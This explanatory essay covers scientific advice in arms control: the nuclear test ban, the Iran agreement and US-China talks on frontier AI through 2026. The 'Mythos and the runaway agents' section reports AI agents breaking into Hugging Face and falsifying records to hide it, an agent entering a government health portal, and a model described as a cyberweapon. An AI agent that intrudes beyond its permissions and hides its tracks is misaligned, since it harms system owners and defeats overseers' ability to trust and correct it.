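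O'Leary was not persuaded that the tests were necessary. Von Hippel remembers the director of the Sandia laboratory then telling her, in effect, that the laboratories could accept a halt to testing if they received as much money as before. He was told that the secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed her at the National Security Council, but that Clinton took her side. Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993. The White House later set a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the department's weapons work, and the stockpile stewardship programme began to replace tests with computer simulations, laser experiments and closer inspection of ageing warheads.

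Von Hippel supported a test ban and wrote his account 26 years after the events, partly from hearsay. Still, the official he describes made experts argue in front of her before she chose, which is a good example of what Alexander George recommended. The account also suggests that the laboratories' consent depended on money as well as physics.

### What very small tests could offer

The moratorium left open what a permanent treaty should count as a test. For the first 18 months of the negotiations in Geneva, the United States wanted to ban every test with a nuclear yield except hydronuclear tests, which release no more energy than about four pounds of TNT. The June 1995 Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Seeks to Resume Underground Nuclear Tests* reported that senior defense officials wanted to allow up to 500 tons, about 250,000 times as much. They planned tests of around 300 tons but wanted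 a margin because yields are hard to predict.

They chose that size because a test of about 500 tons is just large enough to show hydrogen gas igniting inside a modern warhead. Chemical explosives crush a hollow shell of plutonium and start a chain reaction, and the heat ignites a small amount of the gas inside the shell. The burning gas releases a burst of neutrons that makes much more of the plutonium split. Without this step, called boosting, the first stage of the bomb (the primary) would be too weak to set off the much larger second stage. If the laboratories had to rebuild an old primary with new parts, a 500-ton test would give some evidence that it still worked.

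O'Leary's department turned to JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the American government on national security since 1960. Drell chaired the study. Its 14 members included weapons designers and Richard Garwin, whose testimony had embarrassed Richard Nixon over the supersonic airliner. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, concluded that the country could have high confidence in its weapons, on the strength of more than 1,000 past tests, about 150 of them on modern types. They then considered what each size of test would add:

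- Up to four pounds. The laboratories would have to alter the primary so drastically that the test would reveal little about the real weapon. It could confirm that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion, but the existing weapons did not need that confirmation.
- Up to 100 tons. This would show part of the chain reaction before boosting, and the results might mislead.
- Up to 500 tons. This could add to confidence, but only if tests continued indefinitely, because the weapons most in need of a test would be those rebuilt many years later. A treaty that allowed this would no longer be a comprehensive ban.
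- More than 10,000 tons. A really serious defect might require a test this large to prove that a repair had worked.

The last finding weakened the Pentagon's proposal the most, because a 500-ton limit would have undermined the treaty without covering the worst emergency. The panel preferred to rely on a clause that lets a country leave a treaty when its supreme national interests require it. It also recommended cheaper ways to make the weapons more reliable, such as adjusting the supply of boost gas.

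### How far the study influenced Clinton

The JASON panel finished its summary on 3 August 1995, and a week later Clinton decided to seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests* (1995), a Washington Post story printed in the Los Angeles Times, mentions the panel's advice from the week before. But Clinton did not mention JASON in his *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995). He credited assurances from O'Leary and the directors of the weapons laboratories, and later that year he said those assurances had enabled him to make the decision.

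Any influence the study had therefore most likely came through O'Leary. In her statement on the day of the announcement, she promised that the stewardship programme would "sustain a strong scientific and technical base", a phrase that also appears in the JASON summary. This suggests her staff had read the summary, though both texts may have taken the phrase from an earlier departmental plan.

O'Leary already opposed the 500-ton limit in June, so the study did not change her mind about that. But she still accepted the exemption for four-pound tests then, and the United States gave it up in August. This is the change the panel is most likely to have influenced, though there are other possible explanations. JASON had said the year before that hydronuclear tests were probably unnecessary, and France announced on 10 August, hours before Clinton decided, that it too would accept a complete ban.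 Robert Bell, the National Security Council official who explained the decision at a White House press briefing (1995), gave a diplomatic reason for rejecting the 500-ton limit, which was that other countries were very unlikely to agree to it.

In an interview with Mary Palevsky, published in 2007, Drell said the study had made the case that a complete ban was consistent with national security. That describes the study fairly, but the president had wanted a ban since 1993. The study probably had a limited influence, making it easier for him to choose a complete ban and harder for the Pentagon to resist one.

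Some critics doubted that the group was independent. Mello, who opposed the stewardship programme, reviewed JASON's 1994 study of it and objected that Drell and other members had close ties to the Department of Energy (*Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, 1995). Those ties may have helped the advice reach O'Leary, but they also made it less convincing to outsiders.

Clinton attached conditions to his decision, much as John Kennedy had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs in 1963. The laboratories would keep their facilities and experimental programmes, and the country would stay ready to resume testing. Every year officials would certify whether each type of weapon was still safe and reliable. If a weapon essential to deterrence failed, Clinton would be prepared to leave the treaty and test it. The Pentagon did not get the 500 tons it wanted, but this promise covered the same emergency. Bell said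 all the national security agencies had recommended the decision and nobody had been overruled.

### Why the Senate said no

Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until the president submitted two unrelated agreements. Clinton was occupied with NATO enlargement, then with his impeachment and the war over Kosovo. Meanwhile, Senator Jon Kyl quietly collected promises to vote against the treaty. Ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 votes could stop it, and Kyl had them by mid-September 1999, according to Kimball (2009), in *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Two weeks later the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered a quick vote. The Democrats, who had demanded one for months, accepted.

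The three laboratory directors, who had publicly supported the treaty in early 1998, told senators on 7 October that they were cautiously optimistic about maintaining the weapons without tests. USIA (1999), the American government's information agency, reported that all three also worried about losing experienced staff. The Livermore director called the programme an excellent bet but not a sure thing. Most scientists would qualify any forecast this way, but opponents quoted the directors' doubts in the debate the next day.

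Sixty-two senators asked to postpone the vote, but a few opponents of the treaty blocked the delay. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Dannheisser (1999) notes in *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* that this was the first time in the nuclear age that the Senate had rejected an arms control agreement.

Kimball, who campaigned for the treaty, blames political miscalculation and a president who began to lobby only in the last days. He also notes that the administration never commissioned an expert review of the technical disputes before the vote. The National Academy of Sciences later carried one out. In 2002 its panel, which included three former laboratory directors, found that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing and that no country that cheated could be confident of hiding a militarily useful explosion.

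An earlier review would have given undecided senators an answer to the directors' doubts, but it would have had to reach them before Kyl did. The treaty's terms were also an obstacle. A limited allowance for small tests, or an easy exit after ten years, might have attracted moderate Republicans, but other governments had strongly opposed both. JASON's advice had helped Clinton defend the version that was easiest to negotiate abroad but required the most confidence from the Senate.

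Drell correctly warned in 1993 that the laboratories' support would matter in the Senate. It is less clear that the 15 tests would have won Senate approval. Many opponents also doubted that anyone could verify the ban or that other countries would obey it, and tests in Nevada would not have resolved those doubts.

### The test ban today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Von Hippel counted 36 in 2019, and Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in November 2023 left 35. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Even so, an international network of monitoring stations is operating, and only the three countries that have not signed are known to have carried out nuclear explosions since the treaty opened for signature.

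The main dispute is now over the smallest nuclear tests. Clinton admitted in 1995 that existing monitors could not reliably detect them. The Heritage Foundation objected at the time, in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, that a zero limit was therefore impossible to verify. It cited the JASON panel's own view that checking very low yields would require on-site monitors.

In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes two official views from that autumn that seem to conflict. Admiral Richard Correll of US Strategic Command told Congress that neither Russia nor China had conducted a nuclear explosive test, while the CIA was said to believe that both had exceeded the zero-yield standard. Correll and the CIA may have been defining a test differently, since a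 chain reaction can release too little energy for distant instruments to detect. JASON had settled whether the United States needed such tests, but it had not studied in detail how to detect other countries' tests.

### Breakout time and the limits on Iran

Ernest Moniz, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a senior Energy Department official in 1999 and attended the laboratory directors' hearing. In 2015, as energy secretary, he helped negotiate the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran reached with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 14 July. The governments included their experts in the negotiations instead of asking a separate panel for a plan.

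The American team designed the main limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outwards. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3–5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent.

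Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years. If each does 0.9 separative work units a year, a plausible figure, together they do about 4,550 a year. One bomb needs roughly 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent uranium-235.

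| Starting material | Work needed (units) | Time with 5,060 old centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,400 | 14 months |
| Natural uranium and the stock the agreement allowed | 4,400 | Just under 12 months |
| As much 3.67 per cent uranium as needed | 1,500 | 4 months |
| As much 60 per cent uranium as needed | 60 | 5 days |

These rough calculations depend on how much uranium-235 the operators leave in the waste, and they ignore the time needed to rearrange the machines. But they show why the agreement had to limit the stock as well as the centrifuges. Most of the work goes into the first few per cent of enrichment, when there are about 140 atoms of uranium-238 to remove for each atom of uranium-235, so a country with a large store of reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The agreement therefore capped Iran's stock for 15 years at 300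 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, about a quarter of what one bomb would require.

American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Turning the uranium into a usable weapon would take longer.

### What Moniz and Salehi could settle

In February 2015 Iran added Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organization, to its delegation at the nuclear talks, and the United States sent its energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, to work with him. Salehi had earned his doctorate in nuclear engineering at MIT in the 1970s, when Moniz was a young professor there, though they had not known each other. They could check each other's calculations, and both held high enough office to agree to a technical compromise and defend it to their own leaders.

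Scientists at several American national laboratories supported the talks by estimating the breakout time for different combinations of centrifuges and uranium. Negotiators could then see how much tighter one limit had to be if they loosened another. The scientists also studied the reactor that Iran was building at Arak, which could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. The two sides agreed to redesign its core to produce far less plutonium, which removed most of the danger while letting Iran keep a research reactor.

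Negotiators found a similar solution for the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. The United States had wanted the plant closed, and Iran's leaders refused. Under the agreement, about 1,000 centrifuges stayed there, but Iran could not enrich uranium at the site for 15 years and would use part of it to produce isotopes for medicine and industry.

Physicists could not calculate whether a year's warning was enough, because that depends on how quickly governments notice a violation and what they are willing to do about it. It was also not up to Moniz and Salehi to decide whether Iran should enrich uranium at all, how long the limits should last, or when sanctions should end. Barack Obama had conceded some enrichment before the two men met, and a preliminary agreement in 2013 had frozen parts of the programme. The experts joined after the leaders had decided they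 wanted a deal, and found terms both sides could accept. Without them, the talks might have failed over the numbers.

### From the American withdrawal to the end of the agreement

Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, because he could not have won two-thirds of the votes. Congress instead gave itself a chance to disapprove it. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution disapproving it, but the 42 who voted against were enough to prevent a final vote. No Republican senator backed the agreement, although Garwin and 28 other prominent scientists had praised its technical terms in a letter to Obama the month before.

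Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He objected mainly that the limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad, all matters that politicians had settled or set aside. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded the cap on its stock of enriched uranium in July 2019. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, and talks to restore the agreement failed.

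By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimate, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. That month Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure in the agreement to restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise, so no permanent member could veto their return. The sanctions came back in late September. On 18 October 2025, the tenth anniversary of the agreement's formal adoption, Iran declared that it was no longer bound by any of the restrictions.

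### What technical advice could preserve

The best argument for the experts is that governments followed much of their advice even where the agreements failed. The United States conducted no nuclear test explosions for decades after the Senate rejected the test ban treaty. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but kept the moratorium on testing. Under stockpile stewardship, the laboratories continued to certify the weapons each year, so a president who disliked the treaty had no pressing technical reason to test. Iran kept to the limits on uranium from January 2016 to mid-2019.

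An agreement needs support that outlasts the government that signed it. Neither set of experts could find the votes for ratification, but even ratification might not have bound a later president. Bush withdrew from the ratified Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban 23 years after approving it.

The halt in testing has lasted, while the Iran agreement did not. The halt brought the weapons laboratories money, new machines and a reason to keep their scientists, so a powerful domestic group could accept it. Few American interests gained as directly from the Iran agreement. Most American companies still could not trade with Iran, and voters could easily overlook the main benefit, which was that Iran did not build a bomb. This difference in domestic benefits may explain more of the outcome than the quality of the physics, which was high in both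 cases.

### Panels and experts in the negotiating team

A panel such as JASON can tell a government that it does not need something its own officials want. JASON's members did not have to defend the Pentagon's position or reach a deal with France, so they could reject both the four-pound and the 500-ton tests on technical grounds. They could also publish their conclusions, which others could use to challenge officials who disagreed. But a panel usually has to guess what a foreign government will accept.

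Experts in a negotiating team can learn what the other side will accept and change a proposal overnight. No panel in Washington could have worked out the compromise over Fordow, because it depended on what Salehi could persuade Tehran to accept. But experts who negotiate an agreement also become advocates for it. Moniz spent the summer of 2015 defending the agreement to Congress, where opponents had good reason to treat him as a member of the administration that had made it.

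Governments can use both, as they did over several decades for the test ban. From 1976, an international Group of Scientific Experts worked on a system to detect underground explosions. *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls this work critical to the negotiations of the 1990s, because diplomats had a monitoring plan that specialists from many countries had already tested. The equivalent for the Iran agreement would have been an independent review that leading members of both American parties had agreed to in advance. It might have won a few votes, but it could not have satisfied senators who wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether.

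## Who advises governments on frontier AI and what the advice has changed

Nuclear physicists sat at the negotiating table in the Iran talks. In 2026, by contrast, the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier led their countries' talks on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same two men also negotiated over tariffs. Scientists advise governments on AI mainly through panels that take no part in the US-China AI talks.

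| Body | Size | Answers to | Task | Closest link to an international text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2018–21 | 15 | Congress and the president | Recommend national security policy on AI | One recommendation matches the US-China statement of November 2024 |
| Advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023 | 7 | Taskforce chairman, who reported to the prime minister | Advise on the risks of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
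| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–24 | 39 | UN Secretary-General | Propose ways to govern AI internationally | Two proposals are in the Global Digital Compact, 2024 |
| International AI Safety Report, since 2023 | About 100 experts | Participating governments | Summarize the evidence on risks | None on limits to AI |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, since 2026 | 40 | UN General Assembly | Assess the evidence every year | None known |
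| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Up to 24 | US president | Advise on science and technology in general | None known |
| Super Intelligence Force, since October 2026 | 4 leaders | US president and his chief of staff | Coordinate federal AI policy | None known |

### Panels that serve many governments

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chairman is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. For each edition, some 30 governments and a few international organizations nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Bengio and the writers decide on the content.

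The report endorses no policy, so governments that disagree about regulation can all support it. For the same reason, nobody can measure its influence by comparing its recommendations with an agreement. Any influence it has is probably the kind Haas describes, in which experts change how leaders understand a problem. The first full edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts before the evidence is firm may impose useless rules, and one that waits may be unprepared when the danger arrives. Governments faced the same choice over the ozone layer in 1987, but most specialists then at least agreed on the basic chemistry, whereas the experts who wrote the AI report disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems.

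The United States and China both had a member on the advisory panel for the report's first full edition. The second edition no longer had the support of the United States, whose companies build most of the leading AI systems.

The United Nations has used two panels to advise on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the first, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, in October 2023. Its final report, published in September 2024, made seven recommendations, starting with an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. Three days later the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed governments to creating both. This is the clearest match between a panel's advice on AI and an international text.

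The drafting history makes the match less impressive. The first draft of the compact, in April 2024, already contained a scientific panel and a dialogue, so they cannot have come from the advisory body's final report. They could have come from its interim report of December 2023, but people had been calling for an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel for years, and Guterres, who chose the advisers, was sympathetic to the idea. The advisers probably helped to specify an institution that he already wanted.

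The General Assembly set out the new panel's terms in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No country can have more than two members, and the United States and China each have two.

The panel has to produce one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The first was due for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, the subject of the only two limits on AI that American and Chinese leaders have reportedly agreed on.

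### Britain before the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had much more direct contact with his advisers. In June 2023 he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a government taskforce on frontier AI and report directly to him. In September the taskforce gained a seven-member advisory board. Its members included Bengio and Paul Christiano, an American researcher who had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Three others were senior national security officials, including the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and one was a doctor. The seventh was Matt Clifford, another investor, who also represented Sunak in preparing the summit, alongside the diplomat Jonathan Black.

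The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. It warned that the most capable AI models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. Several of Sunak's advisers had been giving that warning in public for months.

The dates limit how much the advisers can have caused. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, before he appointed Hogarth and three months before the board existed. He had met the heads of three leading AI companies in May, and their warnings may have influenced him more than the advisers did. Hogarth had also published an essay in April calling for AI companies to slow down, so Sunak knew what sort of advice he would get. Krasner's problem of like-minded advisers is therefore serious in this case.

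The advisers may still have influenced the declaration's subject. Many governments worried more about discrimination, jobs or false information than about catastrophic accidents, and a summit prepared by other people might have focused on those concerns. Clifford was both adviser and envoy, so he could take the idea from the prime minister's office to foreign governments himself, the step at which most panels lose control of their advice. But the declaration was easy to accept because it imposed no obligations. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement, which had moved well away from the concerns raised at Bletchley.

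### Advice in Trump's White House

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is the modern successor to Eisenhower's committee. Its members now come mostly from business. In March 2026 Donald Trump named the first 13 of the current members, including Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The physicist John Martinis is the best-known scientist among them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, became co-chairman with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office.

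Sacks and Huang were both still advising Trump on AI in October, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), an AFP report. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also places Huang at Trump's meetings with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. Huang understood the hardware well, but Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and Trump was deciding which ones it could sell. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November amid a scandal over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. China's foreign ministry has called the spying accusations groundless.

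On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump called it a "constitution" for companies policing their own technology. China had no part in the accord, and it did not shape the results of the September summit with Xi, which the White House had published four days earlier.

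Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. He prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and American documents now use his term. Four officials lead the force:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge. He was a corporate lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.
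- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive.
- Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, who previously helped to run a large venture capital firm.

All four studied law, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton also has a degree in engineering, and Michael runs the Pentagon's research, but none of them is an AI researcher. Clayton defended the choice by citing the group's "diverse skill sets".

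The force's leaders have authority over their own agencies, so it is not an advisory panel, but it does have to give advice. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role of the federal government. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Trump's announcement named no scientists who would help with the report. It listed the groups the force would deal with: consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Of these, the companies know most about the technology. The Commerce Department has a centre that tests advanced models, but the announcement did not mention it. Unless Clayton has unnamed technical advisers, he will depend heavily on the companies whose products he is supposed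 to assess. Eisenhower was in a similar position before 1957, because most of his advice on nuclear tests came from people who built the bombs.

Clayton also began with a firm opinion, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that falling behind would make the country more vulnerable to adversaries. Experts who think speed is itself dangerous may therefore find him hard to persuade, even if they can reach him.

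### How Chinese leaders hear from scientists

Chinese leaders publish less about their advisers, but they announce some of the lectures they attend. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials, holds regular study sessions, and state media name the specialist who speaks at each one. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured on AI in October 2018. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured on it in April 2025 and also made policy suggestions.

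At the 2025 session Xi called for systems to monitor AI technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. An incident channel with Washington would suit those aims, which Xi stated a year before the events that are supposed to have alarmed him in 2026. But the state media reports did not include Zheng's suggestions. Party officials also choose the subject and the speaker, and they may have drafted Xi's remarks before the lecture. The reports show little more than that a scientist had access to the leaders for an afternoon.

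Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and a winner of the Turing Award, has a more personal connection to Xi, who in June 2024 replied publicly to a letter from him. The published reply concerned Yao's work in training young scientists. Yao has also joined Bengio and other Western scientists in warning of extreme risks from AI. He may have raised those risks with Xi on another occasion, but the public record does not show it.

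Outsiders disagree about what Chinese leaders believe. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, thought Beijing regarded talk of losing control of AI as abstract, according to the Los Angeles Times. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department, doubted that Chinese officials were as ignorant of the risks as they claimed. He pointed out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and sometimes say what they think. Both men were describing the other side in a negotiation, and neither could know what Chinese scientists had told Xi in private.

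### From Geneva to the statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi already seemed serious about an emergency channel. A large American delegation met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls on chips. Sullivan thought Beijing saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

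Expert advice could hardly have resolved that suspicion. A better briefing might have helped if Chinese officials had only lacked information about the risks, but they also distrusted the motives of the people briefing them. Bengio's interim report might have served as common ground because it came from neither government, but it appeared three days after the meeting.

When they met in Lima that November, Biden and Xi did agree that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the published wording was narrower. An army could still use AI to sort warnings from its radars, for example, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

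An American advisory panel had recommended almost exactly this. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with 15 members under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission advised the government to affirm publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Specialists from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had also been meeting since 2019 to discuss AI and security.

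The match is some evidence that the commission had influence, but the commission itself described human control as existing American policy. The Pentagon restated that policy in its 2022 nuclear review, and Britain and France made similar promises the same year. The commission's own contribution was to suggest asking Russia and China to make the same commitment. Biden's officials could easily have thought of that themselves, especially after Geneva, when they needed a subject on which China might agree.

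Sullivan claimed less for the Lima statement than its admirers do. He called it "a breaking of the seal", a sign that the two countries could agree on something about AI. Both gave up little by agreeing, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. The statement also included no means of verification. Verification would be very hard, because an inspector would have to look inside the system that a country least wants foreigners to see.

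### Mythos and the runaway agents

Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks. He recalled that they took a more relaxed view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. By May 2026, the administration was exploring an emergency channel with Beijing. Since the advice had stayed the same, some other change must explain the shift.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it was Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had introduced the month before and kept from the public. People in government and industry regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon because it could break into the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments. The officials said Washington and Beijing were both alarmed. Their account is good evidence of what the White House wanted to say about its motives, but weaker evidence about Beijing, since the officials quoted were American.

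The sequence resembles that of the national security commission whose proposals Washington took up only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But while everyone could see the attacks, officials had to learn what Mythos could do from the people who had tested it, because a new AI model looks much like the last one. The event that prompted the White House to act was therefore partly technical advice, much of it from the company that had built the model.

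Mythos may have led Trump's officials to take up the idea of an emergency channel, but Xi and Biden had already discussed one in 2023, before Mythos.

The summer's accidents came later still. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, describes the best known. During an exercise in July, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face and falsified records to try to hide what they had done. The agents were built with OpenAI's models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal.

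These incidents gave diplomats an example of when a hotline would be useful. If American agents had entered a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an attack. But the White House had begun exploring a hotline at least two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the incidents can at most have made an agreement more urgent.

Rivalry may also explain some of the change. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump felt freer to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. Remler said that leaders of China's top AI laboratories had complained openly about their lack of computing power, and some doubted they would ever catch up. A country that expects to stay behind has reason to want limits on the country ahead, regardless of how it views the risk of losing control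 of AI.

### The agreement of September 2026

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York on 20 September. The Xinhua report in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes their trade talks and includes one sentence about AI. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism. Neither report names a scientist in either delegation.

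Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. According to a White House fact sheet summarized in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. Bessent had focused on the channel during the New York talks.

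Neither government explained what would count as an incident or what one side would have to tell the other. In 1958 experts from both blocs spent seven weeks on such questions before their governments began to negotiate a test ban, whereas in 2026 the leaders announced the channel first. Some specialists have since begun to offer suggestions, too late to influence the agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to run the channel.

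Trade officials may have been the right people to reach the agreement, because Bessent and He had Trump's and Xi's confidence and met often. A dialogue within the trade talks can also continue when other contacts stop. But the two governments often quarrel about tariffs and chips, and those quarrels can disrupt an AI meeting.

### The Shenzhen summit and the missing round

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Safety researchers have recommended such tests for years, and the second edition of Bengio's report discusses them. Bessent did not say where he got the idea, and he could have heard of it from American companies or government testers, who already evaluated new models this way.

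Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Such an agreement would go much further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

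The evidence for the agreement rests on Bessent's account. A second VOA report notes that no written statement from the talks contains it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, which neither government has answered.

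Trump's remarks leave it unclear what he agreed to. He told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but in a speech in Shenzhen the same week he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant different things by the word, but an adviser would need to establish his position before claiming credit for it.

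There appears to be no public report that the separate meeting the two governments had promised for November took place, and so no list of attendees to show whether any scientists were included. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that it would take place on 27 November and that officials were still working out the agenda and who would attend. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still treated it as the next step. The governments may have met without announcing it, treated the leaders' hour in Shenzhen as a substitute, or postponed it.

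Relations had worsened by then. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules that limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Beijing called this economic coercion. Two weeks later three American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, and on 1 December the Chinese commerce ministry accused Washington of "malicious smearing" (WPXI, *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

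## What the record implies for advice on frontier AI

In September 2026 the United States and China promised to warn each other about AI incidents but did not define "incident". An expert panel could help them define the term and could also advise on harder questions, such as whether to limit the most powerful models. Frontier AI meets some of the seven conditions for influence much better than it meets others.

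### Uncertain leaders and divided experts

Leaders face the kind of technical uncertainty that Haas thought gave experts an opportunity to influence policy. Even AI companies often learn what a model can do only after training it. But Haas also thought experts would need a shared account of causes, and AI specialists do not have one.

Forecasts for advanced AI are decades apart. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports a median expert date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May that there was roughly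 a 60 per cent chance of an AI system building its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder (2026).

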